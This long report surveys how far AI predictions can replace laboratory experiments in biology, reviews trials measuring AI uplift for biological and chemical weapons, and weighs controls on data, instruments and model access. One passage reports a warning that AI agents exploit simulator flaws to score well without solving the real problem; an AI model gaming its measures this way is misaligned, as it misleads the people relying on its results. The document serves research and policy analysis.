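Prediction has come closest to replacing measurement in the study of protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months. In 2020 DeepMind entered its AlphaFold 2 model in a contest whose organisers kept newly measured structures secret until teams had submitted predictions. The model's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded 90 as roughly comparable with experiment. King notes that a public database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories had measured fewer than 200,000 structures when DeepMind trained the model, so for most proteins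 the prediction is the only structure anyone has.

Designing a new protein is harder. Researchers often design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, because many medicines work by attaching to something in the body. The hit rate is the share of designs that bind when a laboratory makes and tests them.

Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Anthropic's AI agents a list of targets and a 16,000-word guide, then let them work for 24 to 48 hours without human input into design decisions. The agents chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or their ranking. On the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, a hit rate of 27 per cent. Anthropic's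 *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical hit rate today at 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the blind measurements make the count credible.

Success rates varied widely between targets. On one target 72 of 90 designs bound, and on another, a bacterial protein, none of 90 did. If every design had the average 27 per cent chance of binding, independently of the others, the odds of 90 failures in a row would be about 1 in 2 trillion (0.73⁹⁰), so something about that target made the whole approach fail. The prediction software's confidence scores did not clearly indicate which targets would be difficult. The median scores for the three worst targets were 0.68 to 0.70, against 0.72 for a target where 54 of 90 designs bound.

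The agents' rankings were more useful for comparing designs for the same target. In the three largest campaigns, 49 per cent of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28 per cent of all designs. A top-ranked design used without testing would still have failed about half the time. Nobody measured the structure of any of these designs. Shanehsazzadeh used predicted structures throughout, but still relied on experiments to show whether a design worked.

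Hit rates elsewhere vary even more. *SeedProteo* (2025), from ByteDance, reports results on targets of medical interest, as does Biohub, a research non-profit. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) targeted a protein for which an earlier campaign of 30 designs had found no binder.

| Campaign | Targets | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| *SeedProteo* | 2 | 70–80% |
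| Biohub, small binders | 5 | 36–88% |
| Biohub, antibody-derived designs | 5 | 15–29% |
| Shanehsazzadeh | 15 | 27% (0–80% by target) |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* | 1 | 7% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the teams chose different targets and did not all count weak binding. Even the lowest is a great improvement on early campaigns, in which researchers screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. Better prediction has cut that number to tens, but researchers still have to test those designs to learn which ones bind. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug.

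### Whole cells

Cells are much harder to predict than single proteins. In a typical experiment, biologists turn down one gene and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. A "virtual cell" model is meant to predict those changes. The simplest baseline for comparison always predicts the average response, whichever gene was turned down.

That baseline has been surprisingly hard to beat. The Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, runs a yearly prediction contest. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reported that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines, and that almost all did worse than the baseline on one of the three measures.

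In 2026 teams had the harder task of predicting the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell lines for which they had no such results. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* that a team scores 0 for predicting the average response every time and 1 for matching the real cells as closely as a repeat of the experiment would. On the practice cell lines, half the teams scored below about 0.07. The sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced in November that it had won with 0.44 on the final cell lines. The runner-up scored 0.33.

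*Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (NetEase, 2026) reports that the leading teams in Arc's virtual cell competition relied heavily on real experiments. They looked up what had happened when biologists turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the result for the new cell line. Public data from one common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The third-place team had a large model trained on more than 37 million cells but still combined the model's predictions with existing experiments. Illumina had its own collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines, but the runners-up were two independent researchers who had combined public data from 128 studies. Weapon designers similarly judge a new warhead by comparing it with similar designs that have been tested.

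CellGemma, a model released on 1 December 2026, clearly beat the average. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026) reports that it recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal on one measure, compared with 33 per cent for the baseline and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The choice of measure matters because simple models can match complex ones on some measures and do worse on others, as *VCBench* (2026) points out.

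The CellGemma team then used the model to screen 15,000 compounds for any that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. The model shortened the list of candidates, but the team needed laboratory tests to find out which ones worked. Some did, though the effects varied between cell lines.

### Toxicity and animal tests

A model that predicts toxicity is an alternative to animal tests, which are themselves unreliable. In 2018 toxicologists at Johns Hopkins University reported that their software matched the consensus of past animal results about 87 per cent of the time, averaged over nine common tests. When laboratories repeated an animal test, they got the same result for toxicity only about 81 per cent of the time. By that standard the software was already good enough to replace some tests. But it was trained on animal data, so its score measures agreement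 with animal tests rather than safety in people.

A US law of December 2022 lets drug developers support an application for human trials with methods other than animal tests. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some other medicines, and hoped to make animal testing the exception within three to five years. The alternatives include computer models, tests on human cells and tests on miniature organs grown in the laboratory. Developers would therefore partly be replacing one physical stand-in for the patient with another, and they would still have to run trials in people. About 90 per cent of drugs fail in those trials, according to the Arc Institute, so the existing stand-ins could be much better.

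### Choosing and running experiments

When experiments are quick, an AI system can make mistakes and recover from them. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed short strands of DNA meant to bind to one of two proteins, saw the laboratory results and designed the next batch. Each round took about ten days. The hit rate went from 10 per cent to 4 and then 34 for one protein, and from 0 to 26 and then 42 for the other.

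Some early strands that seemed to bind to the first protein were sticking to the test material instead, and a check in the second round exposed them. All the first designs for the other protein failed because each strand stuck to itself. Experiments revealed both problems within weeks. DNA strands suit this approach unusually well because a laboratory can make many at once and test them in three steps.

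Robots can do some of the bench work. King describes Adam, a system his group built in the 2000s that chose and ran experiments on yeast genes and used the results to update the odds of competing hypotheses. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review newer systems that plan chemical reactions and run them on automated equipment, and one that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. These systems can run only the kinds of experiments that engineers have set up. They also make experiments cheaper, so scientists may well do more of them.

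AI can also save time after an experiment, though instruments still have to measure the sample first. Anthropic gave a model the raw instrument files for one chemical sample, and it calculated a purity of 96.4 per cent in 19 minutes. The contract laboratory's figure was 96.33 per cent, in a report that took four days.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues ran an AI research campaign for the cell contest, whose official scoring system returned only two results a day. The AI agents built their own imitation of that system, used it to judge 4,550 computational trials over 34 days, and submitted 47 entries for official scoring. The first version overstated the official score threefold, and its correlation with the official results was only 0.24. The agents rebuilt it when its scores disagreed with the official ones, and later versions reached a correlation of about 0.8.

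A human researcher also noticed that one of the six measures had stayed at zero, which led to the campaign's largest improvement. The final entry came 102nd of 807 teams, for about $7,700. The agents did most of their work against a substitute, but they needed a small, regular supply of real results to find out where it was wrong.

### Learned models and weapons codes

Most of these models learn patterns from data, whereas a weapons code solves physical equations using measured properties of materials. The braking car from the start of this account shows why the difference matters. In the engineer's equation, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose somebody who knows no physics measures the stopping distance at 30 and 50 km/h on the same dry road and draws a straight line through the two results.

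| Speed (km/h) | Distance from the equation (metres) | Distance from the straight line (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 130 | 83 | 44 |

The line is only half a metre out between the two measurements, but at 130 km/h it gives little more than half the true braking distance. Modern models can fit far more flexible patterns than a straight line, and with enough measurements they would learn the curve. But when the data stop at 50 km/h, many curves fit equally well and give different distances at 130 km/h. The equation gives the right distance on a dry motorway because the same physics applies at every speed, though it fails on a wet road just as the line does.

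Weapons codes have an advantage because they use physical laws that also hold for new designs. Conservation of energy and momentum rules out many wrong answers, even for designs nobody has tested. Biologists have no comparable set of equations for a whole cell, so trust in a learned model depends mostly on how closely the new case resembles its training data. The distinction is not absolute, since weapons codes contain fitted corrections and chemists simulate some molecules from physical laws. The 2022 fusion forecast combined physics simulation with a learned model.

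Living things also vary more than metals do. If the average activity of a gene falls by 10 per cent, every cell may have changed slightly, or a tenth of the cells may have switched the gene off. A model that predicts only the average can't distinguish the two cases, and the difference could decide whether a treatment works. Measurements can also disagree with each other. In the protein study, the two laboratories' initial results matched for 89 per cent of the designs that both had measured. When a prediction fails in an unfamiliar kind of cell, the cause may be something nobody recorded. A model therefore needs testing across many kinds of cell before anyone can say how far to trust it in a new one.

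Biologists can repeat many of their experiments, a great advantage over weapon designers, who cannot order a batch of test explosions. A protein designer can order 30 proteins and have the results in weeks. A model that is wrong most of the time is still useful in this setting, because testing filters out its mistakes.

That advantage shrinks where biologists would most like to use virtual cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) lists rare cell types, diseased cells that do not grow properly in a dish, and tissues that depend on their surroundings in the body. Experiments on these are difficult or impossible. Like weapon designers, biologists who rely on a model in these cases can do little or no testing, but they also lack the equations that weapon designers have.

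### Will substitution come soon?

The argument for replacing experiments quickly starts with AI's rapid progress. In 2025 the best cell models struggled to beat an average, and a year later one recovered 50% more signal than the average did. AI agents now do in two days the design work that used to take specialists weeks per target. King argues that every component of science can already be automated and that the remaining problem is integrating them.

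Automated laboratories could also let models interpolate where they now have to extrapolate. As these laboratories measure more proteins, compounds and cell types, fewer new cases will be very different from known ones. A model's weakness outside its data matters less once the data cover nearly everything people ask about. A model also only has to be about as reliable as the test it replaces, and the toxicity results suggest that this can be a modest standard.

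Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the opposite case in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They argue that as ideas come to take almost no effort to produce, laboratory work becomes the bottleneck. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite advances in computational design, largely because of clinical trials, which need volunteers and time for effects to appear. If designing a molecule takes six months of a ten-year programme, designing it instantly shortens the programme by only 5 per cent.

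Tomašev and colleagues also warn that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. An agent that searches millions of designs for the best predicted result will tend to pick designs whose predictions are too optimistic. They therefore want scientists to use simulations as filters and experiments as the final check. *International AI Safety Report*, an official review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), likewise found that AI systems complemented human researchers and did not replace them. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, but this does not shorten experiments such as two-year trials.

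The argument from pace is convincing for cheap, standard tests with large datasets behind them. Biologists already use predicted protein structures, and laboratories will probably stop running many of these tests routinely. The argument is much weaker for predicting whether a treatment works in a person, where data are scarce and each new result takes years. Most of the evidence so far comes from studies in which scientists tested the predictions before relying on them. Better evidence would come from cases where people acted on a prediction and checked it only afterwards.

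### What reviews conclude about misuse

Chan and colleagues, who reviewed the biosecurity evidence in September 2026, conclude that AI provides uplift, mainly for digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked, though they think the barriers between design and physical work are shrinking. They treat predicting a property, designing a protein and producing a dangerous organism as separate achievements. A high success rate in designing protein binders is therefore poor evidence of AI's ability to help produce weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to their most advanced models as a precaution.

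The need for testing gives some protection against misuse. Legitimate researchers can send their designs to an outside laboratory and learn from the failures, while somebody working in secret has fewer chances to test and would have to rely more on unverified predictions. But a person with harmful aims doesn't have to meet the standard for a medicine, which must be safe and effective for nearly everyone who takes it. Automated laboratories could weaken the protection further if they let customers test designs without much skill or scrutiny. Chan and colleagues therefore judge the risk by who has access to laboratory tools and materials as well as by what the models can do.

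## How much does AI help at a screen, and how much at the bench?

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers measure how much AI helps by giving it to one group, withholding it from a similar group and comparing their results. AI has made a large difference to computer-based tasks. In the laboratory the difference has been small or too uncertain to measure, but those trials used models now more than a year old.

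### How researchers measure uplift

Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it with the internet and AI. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or 1.5-fold. Readers need both figures, because a rise from one person in a million to two doubles the success rate but adds only one success per million people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers usually use "uplift" to mean gains in dangerous abilities, while others use it for any improvement in performance.

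Most participants so far have been novices, because they are easier to recruit than experts and because many people worry that AI could spread dangerous skills to a much larger group. The comparison group normally has the internet, so that information anyone could look up isn't counted as help from AI. Search engines now show AI answers above their results, so researchers have to keep the comparison group from seeing those answers.

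Success can mean a correct answer, a plan that experts rate highly, or a physical sample that passes a test. Written answers are much quicker to collect, but they may not predict laboratory results. In a written test, whoever wrote the question has already noticed the problem and described it clearly, whereas a novice at a bench may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it so badly that a good model gives bad advice. Experts who grade a plan for a weapon also have to guess whether it would work, since nobody can ethically carry it out to check.

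### Results at a screen

The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. The model scored 43.8 per cent and the experts averaged 22.1 per cent, according to Chan and colleagues. Both scores look low because an answer counts only if it picks out all the true statements, and no others, from a list of 4 to 10. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with 4 statements and once in 1,024 with 10.

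The same model did worse on another troubleshooting test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with two of its models, reports results on 108 questions about laboratory instructions that contained deliberate mistakes. No model, including o3, matched the median score of 42 per cent among 19 scientists with PhDs. Whether a 2025 model was "better than experts" therefore depended on the test, and neither test showed what happened when a person followed the advice.

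Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and just over 17 per cent with AI, about a 3.4-fold increase.

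That is still a big improvement, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison is uneven, though, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten of the novices answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did the longer problems, typically one each.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Novices who accepted more of the models' suggestions tended to score higher. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

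AI has had less effect on complete attack plans. Two trials published in 2024, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research organisation RAND with 15 teams, found no statistically significant improvement. The models were far weaker then, and the RAND trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In a much larger trial at Amazon, 527 non-experts wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some worked with an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues found what they called "material uplift" only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards,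 and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the limits.

To count as "material uplift", AI had to improve both new and revised plans on at least one measure, each time by a statistically significant amount and at least a tenth of the scale. The model did not meet this demanding standard in biology, but it may still have helped some people a little. Experts rated 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-quality instructions.

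### Results at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos, the first of the two main laboratory studies. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common task in biology that takes about three days. Five of them could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

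Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison less reliable. The paper gives the comparison group's total after a second attempt as three of five, but it reports only one success in each round, so that total is unreliable.

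The pilot is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of the AI system, which could use video and sound, repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't make this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues then ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks, which included handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA, together stood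 in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

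There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A higher proportion of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

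| Study | People | Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and coding | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 | Written plans | No material uplift | – |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |

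### Why the results differ

The largest studies to measure right answers at a screen and finished tasks at the bench used much the same models, so weak models can't explain the gap between the two settings. The models did perform poorly on one laboratory task, planning how to join pieces of DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often. A better model could correct these errors, so the trial may understate what people could do with AI today.

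Many participants also used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But the novices working at screens also did worse than the models could alone, and they still gained a great deal from AI. In the laboratory, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

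Missing manual skill is the most popular explanation, and it fits the argument that some knowledge can be learned only through practice. But it explains the low completion rate better than it explains why AI made so little difference. Suppose 20 per cent of people can work out a sound plan with the internet and 80 per cent can with AI, but only one in ten of those with a sound plan has the manual skill to carry it out. Then 2 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second succeed. Success is rare in both groups, but people with AI are still four times as likely to succeed.

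AI's advantage would shrink if people could find a sound plan without it. In the laboratory trial, participants without AI had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and instructional videos, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the screen study, every participant received the key scientific paper for one set of virology problems, and on that set novices with AI scored 53 per cent, against 58 per cent for those without. AI seems to help most when information is hard to find or time is short.

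More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. The organisers had overestimated how much a novice needs a teacher, at least for this task.

The trial was also too small for such a difficult set of tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from about 7 per cent to 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time, so the trial can't rule out a doubling. The pooled estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, which makes an effect as large as the one at the screen less likely, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

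With more time, the AI group might have turned its lead in the early stages into more finished work, or the others might have caught up. The trial also left out obstacles that a person working alone would face, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### Trials with newer models

No laboratory trial of the models released in 2026 appears to be finished. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial of written plans, which showed no significant effect, and laboratory trials that were still at an early stage.

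Laboratory trials take much longer than developers usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. In a commentary published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers estimates that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. He proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything useful. That schedule would suit models whose safeguards developers can tighten after release, but not models that anyone can download.

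### Novices, trained scientists and states

A novice lacks background knowledge, practice, equipment and the judgement to spot a wrong answer. AI supplies some of the knowledge and helps a little with the judgement. A trained scientist already has the practice and the judgement, so AI can save them time or fill gaps in their knowledge of a neighbouring field. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

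The evidence on trained scientists comes almost entirely from written work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, half the participants had PhDs and half were students. With AI, accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, though neither change was statistically significant. In April 2026 Anthropic reported trials of its Claude Mythos Preview model in which PhD-level biologists planned virology work and more dangerous scenarios. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

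No published trial seems to have measured what AI adds for experts at the bench. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who edited genes successfully with an AI system that planned the experiments. They also report three experiments in which a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. These demonstrations relied on the equipment and staff of a working laboratory, and they do not show how much worse the researchers would have done without AI.

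States already have specialists, laboratories and secret data, so their percentage gain from AI may be small. A small gain for a state could still matter more than a large one for a novice, because the state can act on it. The US Energy Department reached a similar conclusion about fast computers in 1998, expecting them to help China far more than a country with no test data. Nobody can run a randomised trial on state weapons programmes, so estimates of how much AI helps states depend on expert judgement.

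Developers can observe some real use of their models. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary (Gounder, 2026). State-backed research groups were among the users, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). That headline makes a stronger claim than Gounder's description, since research that could support a weapon may have another purpose. The cases show that trained people ask AI for help with risky work, but without a comparison group they don't show how much it helped.

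### What developers and governments conclude

Developers have become more worried over the past two years, though mostly without new laboratory evidence. In 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and added the safeguards for that level as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent gave meaningful help. Such a classification means the developer can no longer rule out a danger, which is a weaker claim than that people have become more capable.

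Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it could replace rare experts and help create new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic put its Mythos 5 model at the lower level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if they had access to it without safeguards.

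Anthropic changed its definition of the higher level in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so its judgements before and after may not be directly comparable. In September it again concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest models fell short of replacing rare experts. In November it released version 5.2 of the model in two forms. Fable is public and has strong biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

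Most of the evidence behind these judgements comes from tests done at a screen. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used experts who probed the model for dangerous help, the two written trials, and a set of automated tests, only one of which concerned the higher level. This is reasonable evidence about knowledge and planning but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could carry out the work, and the company is also judging its own product.

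Government testers have found a similar pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at some laboratory troubleshooting and could increasingly automate parts of experimental planning. The Los Alamos pilot is the main public evidence from a government laboratory about novices at the bench, but its researchers considered it too small to settle the question. They recommended that later studies focus on how AI helps people at each stage, rather than mainly on reaching statistical significance. Both aims matter, as the work by Hong and colleagues shows. Tracking the stages revealed progress that the final count had hidden, but only a larger trial could show whether that progress leads to more finished work.

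## Which controls could fit AI that replaces experiments?

Developers need data and computing power to train an AI model that can help with laboratory work, and the user needs access to the model, materials and a laboratory. Governments could control any of these. They did something similar with nuclear weapons by guarding test data, simulation codes, fast computers and fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear explosion requires).

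People disagree about how closely AI controls should follow nuclear ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should track and guard advanced AI chips much as they guard fissile material. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against restricting access to AI. They thought restrictions would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling, and would concentrate power in a few organisations. They preferred to strengthen defences against harmful uses of AI.

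In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues also doubt that older security methods fit biology well. Sherwood-Randall, who led the project at Harvard, was once deputy head of the US Energy Department, which builds the country's nuclear weapons. The report describes a threat spreading from state programmes to many new actors, which makes it harder to deter attackers by blocking them or threatening punishment.

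Both sides have a point, because the comparison works well for controls on scarce, physical things but poorly for controls on things that anyone can copy.

### Data

Governments keep nuclear test records secret partly because other countries cannot easily reproduce them. Some biological data are also hard to reproduce. A laboratory may need months of skilled work to learn how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, whereas almost anyone can rent computing power. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that restricting data could be one of the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological AI models, and proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels.

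| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else, which is the vast majority of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Which hosts an animal virus can infect, and similar traits | Users with a confirmed identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
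| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Advance screening and the strictest security |

Some early evidence suggests that data matter this much. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. But nobody has systematically measured which datasets contribute most to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and say the levels would need revising if models could learn the same things from less sensitive data.

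The most serious objection is that restrictions could slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which would help once people recognise the outbreak. But the COVID-19 vaccines drew on years of earlier research into related viruses, so vaccine researchers would also need dependable access between outbreaks.

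Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and applicants find it hard or impossible to appeal. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers using the most sensitive data would send their programs to a secure computer and receive only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY already does this with English health records. Training a large AI model this way would need far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for the system so that small laboratories can use it.

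The levels are still a proposal. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but the White House is pushing to train AI on large scientific datasets as fast as possible. The proposal would also cover only new data and leave public what laboratories have already published, so each year of delay means more data that the controls won't cover.

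The United States has gone further with the equipment that produces data. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also writes the chip export rules, placed controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument, one that measures many features of single cells at once and one that analyses whole proteins. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (Federal Register, 2025) explains that these instruments produce large, high-quality datasets that could train AI for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, links between brains and machines, new materials and "possibly biological weapons".

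Exporters need no licence to sell to a group of mostly allied countries. Officials will normally refuse sales to China and several other countries, and decide the remaining cases one by one. The Bureau expected about 1,170 extra licences a year.

The same instruments help doctors study cancer and immune disease, so refusing a sale can hold back ordinary medicine. To limit this harm, the Bureau exempted instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices. The exemption protects hospitals better than research laboratories, which often use instruments without such clearance. The control could also encourage China to make its own instruments, as India did with supercomputers. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president. WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025), a law firm's analysis, found that most of the export controls issued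 in those weeks appeared to escape the new administration's freeze on regulations. The control on these instruments appears to remain in force.

Developers can also filter their own training data, much as weapons laboratories published general methods but held back test results. The clearest recent measurement of the effect comes from computer security. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 per cent for the previous model.

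Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. An open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so the public could already get a model slightly better at hacking than the filtered one.

Filtering may work better in biology than in hacking. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, while knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Even so, in tests of filtered biological models, people have partly restored the missing abilities, so Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough on its own. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that filtering would be more durable if the most hazardous data were also hard to obtain. Filtering is voluntary, so its effect depends on how many developers do it.

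### Models

Weapons laboratories let only cleared staff use their codes, and the Oak Ridge centre distributes less sensitive ones under licence. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar controls for AI. Providers would sort their tools into tiers by risk, decide who counts as a legitimate user of each tier, and verify applicants' identities. A provider that manages access can also see how people use the tool.

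Controlling who may use a model matters more for specialised biological models than for chatbots. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests because users write them in ordinary language. The input to a model that works on DNA or protein sequences does not show what the user wants, so the model cannot refuse. Chan and colleagues therefore consider access control the most important safeguard for these models.

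Developers currently decide mostly for themselves who can use their models, as Anthropic does when it offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. NTI's framework has no legal force.

Vetting does little good if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the developer's checks. There is a little more law on securing weights. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of weights, was never enforced.

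The main objection is that many useful models are already open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries. The survey's researchers examined 57 leading tools closely, and 82.5 per cent of these had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open. They found no sign that developers restricted the more dangerous tools more tightly.

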